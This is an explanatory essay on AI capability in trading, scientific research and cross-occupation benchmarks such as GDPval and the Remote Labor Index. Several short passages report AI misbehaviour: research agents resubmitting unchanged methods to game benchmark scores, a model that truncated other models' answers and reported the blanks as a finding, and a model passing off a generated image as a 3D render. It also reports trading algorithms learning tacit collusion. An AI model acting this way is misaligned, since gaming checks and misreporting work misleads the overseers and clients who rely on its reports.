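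average return − (standard deviation)² ÷ 2

and Gemini's standard deviation of 38.5% a day turns that into −6.4%. All four models could explain the Kelly criterion when betting on a coin. They just didn't apply it to the market. When Elm Wealth told stronger versions to "read" its book on bet sizing, Claude cut the standard deviation of its daily returns from 19.5% to 4.8%, so this fault looks fairly easy to fix.

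### Many copies in one market

In Wang's replay of 2020, the agents had 69% of their money in shares at the February peak, 14% at the low in March and 42% at the end of June. Agents that managed $1 trillion and behaved this way would have sold more than $300 billion of shares in about five weeks. The agents' trades did not affect prices in the replay, but in a real market sales that large would push prices down and could set off more selling. In October 1987, programs that sold automatically as prices fell contributed to a drop of more than 20% in a day. Copies of one system may make the same errors in any job, and in a market those errors also change the prices everyone else faces.

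It is uncertain how similarly copies of a model would trade. Gemini played Elm Wealth's game in much the same way ten times, but two of Wang's runs with the same model typically ended five percentage points apart, and Alpha Arena's models made very different decisions when given identical instructions. Human approval could also slow a rush to sell, though it would help less if thousands of customers were advised to sell on the same morning. The German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026, but its customers must approve every trade (Hong, 2026, *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*).

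Trading algorithms might also learn to cooperate against other traders. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Several algorithms, each with private information about an asset's value, traded it repeatedly and learned by trial and error which orders were profitable. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would. This kept their profits high and prevented prices from revealing their information.

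The algorithms learned to trade cautiously in two ways. When prices contained little random noise, an algorithm could detect a rival's aggressive trading from the price and respond by trading aggressively itself, so both earned more by holding back. When prices were noisy, algorithms that happened to lose money on an aggressive trade stopped trying such trades, even though they would have been profitable on average. In this second case, all the algorithms ended up trading cautiously without any threat of retaliation.

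Either way, other traders get worse prices, and the algorithms keep profits that competition should remove. The evidence comes from a simulated market, and slides from the Jacobs Levy Center (2024) list the work among experiments on "synthetic data". The algorithms were also much simpler than language models. In a real market, an outsider could enter and compete the profits away, unless its own algorithm also learned to collude. Regulators would have trouble with either kind of collusion, because competition law mostly requires an agreement and these algorithms never made one.

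## Scientific research

A researcher tries to find out something nobody knows yet, so she has no answer to check her work against. A translator can compare her English with the German original, and an accountant can compare the ledger with the bank's record, but a researcher usually has to build her own test. These tests take far longer in some fields than in others, and AI has advanced furthest in the fields where they are quick.

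### From a question to a published result

Suppose an economist wonders whether teenagers would learn more if school started an hour later. She picks this question over dozens of others because the change would be cheap and could affect millions of pupils. She reads earlier studies and finds that schools that start later get better results, but that most of these schools are in richer towns. She hypothesises that a later start raises maths scores by 0.1 standard deviations because pupils sleep longer.

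She then designs a trial and draws lots to decide which schools change their timetable. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, she needs roughly

pupils in each group = 16 ÷ (effect size)²

which comes to 1,600 pupils for an effect of 0.1 and about 180 for an effect of 0.3. (The true number is higher, because whole schools switch together and pupils at the same school tend to be alike.) A year later she analyses the scores. If she compares 20 unrelated outcomes and the later start affected none of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one looks statistically significant, so she should say beforehand which one counts. Finally she writes a paper, and two or three other researchers advise a journal on whether to publish it.

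| Step | What shows whether it went well | How long that takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a question | Whether the answer turns out to matter | Years |
| Reading | Looking up the cited studies | Hours, though a missed study may never come to light |
| Forming a hypothesis | The test itself | As long as the test |
| Designing the test | Colleagues' criticism and a small pilot | Weeks |
| Running the test | Somebody else repeating it | As long as the first time |
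| Analysing | Another person redoing the sums on the same data | Hours or days |
| Writing up | Reviewers comparing the claims with the evidence | Months |
| Judging other people's work | Whether the work holds up | Years |

The economist can fix a mistake in her analysis in a few days, but if she chose a question whose answer nobody can use, she has lost the whole year and may not find out for several more.

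### How long a test takes

The Tennessee trial of Khan Academy's AI tutor took two school years, which is normal for social science. Laboratory biology is faster, at least for a first result. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), the company Chai Discovery went from an AI's antibody designs to laboratory tests in under two weeks, though testing a drug in patients takes years more. In computer science, the experiment is often just a program. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that could test a new way of training a small model in about half an hour.

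Testing 100 ideas one after another would take about two days if each test took half an hour, nearly four years if each took two weeks, and a century if each took a school year. Biologists save time by testing hundreds of designs at once, but an economist running experiments in schools can't easily find hundreds of sets of schools.

Mathematicians mostly don't run experiments, but someone has to check their proofs. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that this usually takes months for a significant result. Software can now do most of the checking.

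### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step. Suppose a student wants to prove that two even numbers add up to an even number. She first defines an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k. Her proof says that a = 2k and b = 2m, so a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). Each step must follow from a rule. The last one uses the distributive law, which is already in Lean's shared library, Mathlib. If she wrote 2(k + m + 1) by mistake, the kernel would reject the proof. The kernel applies the same checks no matter who wrote the steps or how they thought of them, so the method suits AI very well.

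The kernel can't tell whether she defined her terms properly. If she had typed n = 4k, it would accept a correct proof about multiples of four, and she might mistake it for a theorem about even numbers. In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any such proof, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

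1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow work for people. Johan Commelin and others began translating a theorem by the Fields medalist Peter Scholze in December 2020, and the part that worried Scholze most took them about half a year (Quanta Magazine, 2021). AI can now both find a proof and write it in Lean.

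### Two Millennium Prize problems

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by its speed becoming infinite at some point, even when the forces pushing the fluid are, as Quanta Magazine puts it, mathematically well-behaved. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that it can. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* calls the equations "fatally flawed".

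OpenAI formalized the whole result in Lean, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. People had also been getting close to solving the problem. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about his progress on it with Levent Alpöge, which built on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Rumours circulated among mathematicians about where OpenAI's proof had come from, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. Lean can't settle that dispute, because its kernel checks whether a proof is correct, not whose ideas it uses. Buckmaster held back one result because he hadn't yet verified it in Lean (Computational Complexity, 2026).

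The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million. A standard formula estimates 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate can never be far off, because for any x above about 2,700 the error is less than

√x × ln x ÷ (8π)

or about 550 when x is a million. The limit comes from the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is

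ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4 and the other negative even numbers, and also at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of those other points have real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal 2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organisation and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed a statement of "full confidence" in it the next day. Buzzard's first question was easy to answer here. People had already added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes, so neither Alpöge nor Claude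 chose the wording. Alpöge's code also proves a more general version of the hypothesis, which the endorsement doesn't cover.

Alpöge had a large part in finding the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took months, whereas Torres reports that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* says the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. It's hard to say how much expertise it needed, since the account comes from an employee of Claude's maker.

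Progress was fast. In spring 2025 mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it improved slightly on the best known solutions to 23 of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it improved a longstanding result about how many of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The full proof followed about three months later.

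Hardly anyone understands the proof yet. Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read a page every two minutes, eight hours a day, would need over four working years to finish. His short note on the main ideas didn't help much, and one expert told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person". Mathematicians usually want a proof for its ideas, which they can use on other problems, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas from this one to take years.

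Neither proof required anyone to choose a good question, because the Clay Mathematics Institute had put both problems on its prize list in 2000. Lean could also check whether an attempt had succeeded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a prediction by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that the same methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". The economist's question about school hours can also be tested, but only once a year, so an AI would get very little practice.

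### Designing proteins

Many drugs work by sticking to a particular protein in the body and blocking it. Designing a small protein that does this, called a binder, means choosing a three-dimensional shape that fits the target and then a sequence of amino acids that will fold into that shape. Biologists have had specialised AI models for both steps for several years.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that its general-purpose models can do protein design by reasoning and writing code. For one target, the model first proposed how the target and its binder might interact, then wrote code to explore shapes that would support that interaction, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and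 picked the candidates to test. The protein company Onava tested 322 of them in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

All five targets had at least one hit, but oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 for one target and only one for another. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported a 19% hit rate, though with a partly different set of targets. In a second experiment, GPT-6 models redesigned parts of antibodies that already bound to a target, which is much easier than starting from nothing, and 66% to 70% of the new versions still bound.

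An 11% success rate would be disastrous in accounting. Here it's useful, because the laboratory identifies the failures and the biologist throws them away. At that rate, 26 designs give a 95% chance of at least one binder:

1 − (1 − 0.109)^26 ≈ 0.95

A biologist could test 26 designs in one batch. If only one design in a hundred worked on a target, she would need to test about 300.

GPT-6.2 relied on specialised models for the sequences and the screening, so the experiment doesn't show that it could do the whole job. OpenAI also says that its models are weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence. Binding is also an early step towards a drug. A binder may stick to the wrong proteins, break down in the blood or be toxic, and testing for these problems takes far longer. Other general models can design binders too. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that some of the 1,320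 binders its Claude models had designed for 15 targets worked when outside laboratories tested them, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026).

### AI agents that do alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Chen and colleagues had AI agents work on ten kinds of model misbehavior, such as deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open models.

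The agents went through most of the steps of research. Four of them surveyed the literature. Another five then worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, described it in a short paper, trained the model and sent it to a separate program for scoring. On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

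share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A method that raised honesty from 40% to 55% would close a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed on any one of them scored zero overall.

For each of the ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Surveying the literature seems to have helped. When Chen and colleagues removed that step from the work on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, although this compares only two runs.

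For seven of the failures, the team also collected ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest favoured the agents. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents could test their ideas and fix the ones that failed. For three of the failures, no human idea improved the scores while leaving the model's general abilities intact, and a second attempt often solves that sort of problem. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods get scores with some random error, the top score will be about 2.6 standard deviations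 too high. The trial therefore shows that agents can beat experts' first guesses, but it probably doesn't show that they are better researchers.

People had also done the steps that are hardest to check, deciding which failures mattered and which benchmarks measured them. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating on those benchmarks in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A human researcher does much the same by reporting only the one significant outcome out of 20.

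### Writing papers and reviewing them

Some AI systems carry out entire research projects. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024, proposes an idea in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes up the results. In 2025 the company submitted three papers written by a later version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference, with the organisers' permission. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. Workshops have lower standards for acceptance than the main conference, so this result put the system at about the level of a promising student.

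Writing the text is now the easy part of producing a research paper. About half of new mathematics papers disclose some use of AI, according to Quanta Magazine, and the true share is probably higher. But David Holmes, a mathematician who helped draft a declaration on AI that thousands of his colleagues have signed, notes that besides writing a paper, an author takes responsibility for it and can answer questions about it. Hexagon, a new website for mathematics papers, requires contributors to state how much of their paper they understand.

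AI also helps judge papers, at least when the task is finding errors. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. A human reviewer would have needed weeks just to read it, but readers using AI models reported problems within hours, as Torres describes.

### Choosing what is worth doing

Taste, as researchers call it, is the ability to judge whether a project deserves a year of somebody's time, which is different from finding an error in a proof. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, using proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two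 points.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs. The team estimated that another researcher would do so in 77% of pairs. With so few pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times in twenty, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. Almost all the models the team tested scored within that range.

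Models have long been better at writing research proposals than at choosing between them. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* describes a Stanford study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote proposals that could compete with human experts' but evaluated proposals less convincingly.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six newer models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose much the same problems and general methods as the researchers, but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. In the economist's field, that would be like proposing a study of sleep and school results without thinking of assigning schools at random. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals only slightly below the real papers for presentation, but far below them for chance of success. The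 AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so most of them were not neglected opportunities.

### Whether judgement is a separate ability

The low scores on *TASTE* could mean that models lack an ability that researchers have, or that the test measures it badly. There are good reasons to doubt the test. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Nobody carried out the projects to see which ones worked, so the answers only record which proposals researchers liked. When the team posted *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seem to have given too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

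Other tests have similar problems. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but its creators suspect that citations are a poor measure of quality. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) rely largely on reviewers' opinions of 1,099 real proposals, and reviewers can be wrong too.

Measurement error doesn't explain why people did better, though. Researchers and models judged the same pairs, and errors in the answer key would pull everyone's score towards 50%, yet the researchers reached 77%. Some of their agreement may come from shared fashions, since people in a small field read the same papers and talk to each other, but probably not all of it. General ability didn't seem to help the models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best at long practical tasks when Baig and colleagues tested them, yet they scored near chance.

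Training is a likely cause of models' weaker judgement about which projects are worthwhile. A model can attempt millions of proofs and programs, and a computer can check each one within minutes. It gets very little feedback on whether a project was worth a year's work, because the answer takes years to arrive and often depends on someone's opinion. If this is right, models won't acquire this judgement just by getting better at mathematics, but they could still learn it from better data.

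Quick trial and error can partly replace judgement. Chen and colleagues started 30 of their runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. When a test takes half an hour, an agent can try a bad idea and drop it without losing much time. The economist gets one trial a year, so most of her success depends on what she chooses to test.

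The same experiments could help settle the question. The agents described each method in writing before they knew how it would perform, and the scores are on record. Researchers and models could read pairs of those descriptions and guess which method scored higher, and the right answers wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion. If models matched the researchers, their poor results on *TASTE* would probably reflect how it measures taste. If they still did much worse, they would be missing something that experienced researchers know.

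## Testing one system on many occupations

Separate tests can't show whether an AI is better at translation or accounting, because the tests have different judges and standards of success. To compare one system's work across occupations, researchers have to write and judge all the tasks in the same way.

### How GDPval works

OpenAI's *GDPval* is the best-known test of this kind, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) took the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and picked the best-paid occupations in each that people do mostly on computers. The list includes lawyers, software developers, private detectives and concierges. It also includes registered nurses, although they do much of their work away from a computer.

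Professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks from real requests in their line of work. Reviewers, some of them from the same occupation, sent drafts back for revision before approving them. The conference poster for *GDPval* shows a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, where new members can stay on the property while they buy or build a home. The concierge is given a list of the steps for booking these stays and a file of screenshots, and has to write the procedure as a branded PDF that works on paper and on screen.

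A professional's PDF serves as the comparison. An expert in the occupation sees the task and two unlabelled PDFs, one by the professional and one by a model, and ranks them, as Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains. (Removing the labels doesn't hide everything, since somebody who reads a lot of AI documents may recognise the style.)

The last step is to add up the results, which depend on how ties are counted. If the AI's work is better in 40 out of 100 comparisons, the human's is better in 40, and 20 are ties, the two sides are equal. But the AI's win rate is 40%, while its rate of wins and ties is 60%. OpenAI's headline scores count wins and ties together, so a model can pass the 50% "parity line" while losing more often than it wins.

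In September 2025 the best model won or tied 47.6% of the time. In the version OpenAI presented at ICLR 2026, the best model reached about 74%, which is above parity however one counts ties. Claude models did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and calculation and lost mostly on formatting. The most common fault was failing to follow instructions, and Gemini and Grok often left out a file the task asked for. Better prompts and supporting software raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

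The 74% is an average and a poor guide to any one occupation. The human judges used a public set of 220 tasks, or five per occupation. If a model had a 74% chance of success on every task and each task were compared once, it would by luck succeed on three or fewer of the five tasks in about 39% of occupations.

The average also depends on how much each occupation counts. The United States has roughly 70 registered nurses for every concierge. A model that succeeded on 90% of concierges' tasks and 50% of nurses' tasks would average 70% if the two occupations counted equally, but about 51% if they were weighted by number of workers.

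### Ratings without people

Experts with 14 years' experience are expensive, so few organisations can rerun GDPval with human judges each time a new model comes out. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is an automated version. Models get a command line and a web browser, do the GDPval tasks, and compete against each other in blind comparisons, with software as the judge. The results go into an Elo rating, a system that chess players use:

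chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Artificial Analysis sets the scale by fixing the rating of one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating, 1866, so the formula predicts that judges will prefer its work to DeepSeek's 82% of the time.

Nobody can convert a rating of 1866 into a win rate against professionals, because no professional has a rating. The ratings could be the same whether every model on the list was better or worse than a competent concierge. Entering the professionals' own files as another competitor would solve this if the software judged them fairly, but it might not. OpenAI's automated grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them.

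Small differences in rating mean very little too. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released two months after Opus 5.5, is rated 36 points lower, at 1830. That gap implies that judges would prefer Opus 5.5 about 55% of the time, and the margins of error on the two ratings overlap.

### The Remote Labor Index

Whereas GDPval's tasks imitate paid work, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 projects that clients paid for, collected from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. For each project, the freelancer supplied the client's brief, the files, the finished work, the hours and the price. The projects were worth $143,991 in total. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a minority of large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $630.

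Three people compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether the AI satisfied the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept the work. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard. Scale Labs reports that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds because nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree on 95% of them.

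Manus, the best agent at the launch in October 2025, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Agents handed in amateurish drawings, videos that stopped too early and files that wouldn't open. In some sets of architectural pictures, the house changed from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and data retrieval.

By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) and others reported. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that people had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The current figure is 15.8%, equivalent to 38 of the 240 projects.

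The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes generous test conditions. Each agent had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for the other models. If it had spent the full $150 on every project, the total would have come to about $950 for each of the 38 accepted projects, more than the freelancers' average price.

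Two projects show how the systems fell short. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models', but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a new bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly came from was misshapen and had no surfaces.

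Catching that trick requires opening the 3D file and looking around the room. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to do such checks and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. But it ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. This is some reassurance about the rankings in automated tests like Artificial Analysis's, but the inflated pass rates are a good reason not to treat an AI judge's pass rate as the share of work that clients would accept.

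Scores rose again in the autumn. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives Anthropic's November figures as 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen from six of 240 projects to 99 in about a year. Hinchcliffe, an industry analyst, warns against reading these scores as the share of the world's jobs that AI can do. One reason is that the developers took the projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and left out physical work, work that clients can judge only after a long time, and work that needs direct contact with a client, such as tutoring.

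### Harder tasks and longer tasks

Agents' Last Exam, a test from a Berkeley team led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, covers more kinds of work. According to Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam*, more than 250 industry experts helped build its 1,490 tasks, which cover 55 fields and follow the US government's classification of occupations. The strongest system in the original test, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, passed 26.2%. Systems passed over 60% of tasks in computational mathematics and agriculture, but under 30% in education and visual media. The average for all systems, including weak ones, was 2.6% on the hardest tier, though Clauday's headline attributes that figure to the best agent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's reported score was 59.3%.

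METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures something different, the length of task that an AI can finish. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. METR times people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. A simple version of such a curve is

chance of success = h ÷ (h + t)

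where t is the time a person needs and h is the model's "time horizon", the length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of 10 hours would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person two and a half hours, and on 20% of those that take a working week of 40 hours. The reliability that the user wants therefore makes a large difference. On the same curve, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about six minutes. Anthropic's Mythos preview, which could do 3.1-hour software tasks 80% of the time in May 2026, would have a horizon of over 12 hours by this formula, although METR fits the steepness of the curve to the data and would get a somewhat different number.

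A time horizon is only useful if longer tasks are harder. For software they generally are, since a longer program has more parts that can go wrong. The Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern in the Remote Labor Index and found that models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, or slightly more often. Models can't write down the notes of a recording, which a trained musician can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. So a 12-hour horizon in software doesn't mean that a model can do even one hour of an architect's work.

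### Giving an AI a researcher's job

Epoch AI took another approach and tested models on its own employees' work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an early attempt in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents tasks that he did regularly, and the agents failed all of them.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the later, larger version gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

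Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with work that met 65% of the criteria for human employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count this as failure because a supervisor would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Someone who read only the report might have believed this, though a person who knew the subject would probably have suspected that the limit was the cause.

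The 65% understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove each task once a model masters it, the score can stay low even as AI does more of the job.

In November the institute repeated the exercise with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

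### Why the scores differ so much

In the first half of 2026, the best model won or tied about 74% of the time on GDPval, while the top published score on the Remote Labor Index was 4.2%. Both tests count an AI's work as a success if it's at least as good as a professional's, so the standard of acceptance can't explain most of the gap. Project length can't either, if models really do as well on long freelance projects as on short ones.

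File formats probably matter most. GDPval mainly requires documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which a model can produce by writing text or code. Many freelance projects end in a video, a recording or a 3D model, and the worker has to operate specialised software and then check the result by watching it, listening to it or rotating it. The early successes on the Remote Labor Index, which included reports and data retrieval, fit this explanation. If it is right, scores should rise as models get better at operating software, which they have been doing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Astra taking about half as long per task.

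Tests also differ in how much context they give the model. The concierge's task comes with only the two files it requires. In APEX-Agents, a test built on the work of investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, the model has to find the relevant files among many irrelevant ones, according to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*. Epoch's own tasks require the model to learn the house style from examples. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic from many such examples, it put in so much information that the chart was hard to read, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. Patwardhan and colleagues found that giving models more context improved their work on GDPval. An employer who writes thorough briefs may therefore get much better results from the same model than one who doesn't.

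The standard of acceptance explains why Epoch's results look both good and bad. If every task has 20 criteria and a model meets 13 on each, it scores 65% without completing any task. The seven it misses may also be the hard ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

Some test builders also make their tasks harder on purpose. The professionals who wrote the tasks in APEX-Agents used AI to find ways to make them harder, and Epoch AI thinks it's unclear how different this made the tasks from ordinary work. A system could score low on such a test and still do well at the routine work that fills most people's weeks.

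Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose occupations by their share of GDP or from O\*NET, as GDPval and Agents' Last Exam do, because many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and it leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track what the best models are worth to their buyers, but it would be a poor test of whether an AI is human-level because most people don't work in fields like chip design.

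Even the ranking of the models can change from one test to another. Fable 5.2 has nearly twice Opus 5.5's automation rate on freelance projects but ranks slightly below it on the automated GDPval. An employer who wanted 3D models and one who wanted reports could reasonably buy different systems.

### Which of the six occupations the tests cover

Of the six occupations in the earlier sections, only accounting is on GDPval's list. The other tests fill some of the gaps.

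| Occupation | Closest tasks in these tests | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | None on GDPval's list | The whole occupation |
| Accounting | Accountants and auditors (GDPval) | Keeping the same books month after month |
| Teaching | Education (Agents' Last Exam) | Pupils, and what they remember later |
| Psychotherapy | Social workers and nurses (GDPval) | Treating a patient |
| Trading | Investment analysts (GDPval), quantitative trading (GDPx) | A long record of profits |
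| Scientific research | Research design (Epoch), biology and materials science (GDPx) | Experiments that take years |

Tests across many occupations cover teaching and psychotherapy poorly because a judge can't compare two terms with the same child the way they can compare two files in an afternoon. GDPval could easily include a lesson plan, but to test the teaching itself, researchers would have to run trials like those in schools and repeat them for each new model. An average across many occupations therefore mostly reflects work that produces a file, even when the list of occupations looks broad.

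### From tasks to a job

GDPval tests only the writing of the concierge's PDF, which is a small part of her job. Someone at the club first had to notice that staff were making mistakes with bookings and decide that a written procedure would help, and someone had to take the screenshots. Afterwards the concierge has to get her colleagues to follow the procedure, update it when the software changes, and calm down a member whose house isn't ready.

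A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Imagine that she works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them on self-contained documents like the PDF. An AI now drafts them all. Briefing it and checking its drafts takes her a fifth of the time that writing them used to take, or two hours. The AI's work is at least as good as hers 74% of the time, and she redoes the other 26% herself, which takes another 2.6 hours. She has saved 5.4 hours, or 13.5% of her week. If the AI's drafts were always as good as hers, she would save eight hours, or 20%. (The hours are invented. She might save more if some of the losing drafts were good enough to use, and less if checking them took longer.)

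The proportions would differ for a proofreader or a programmer, who may spend nearly all day on work that a model can receive and return as files. But the concierge is closer to the usual case. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on computers, but points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

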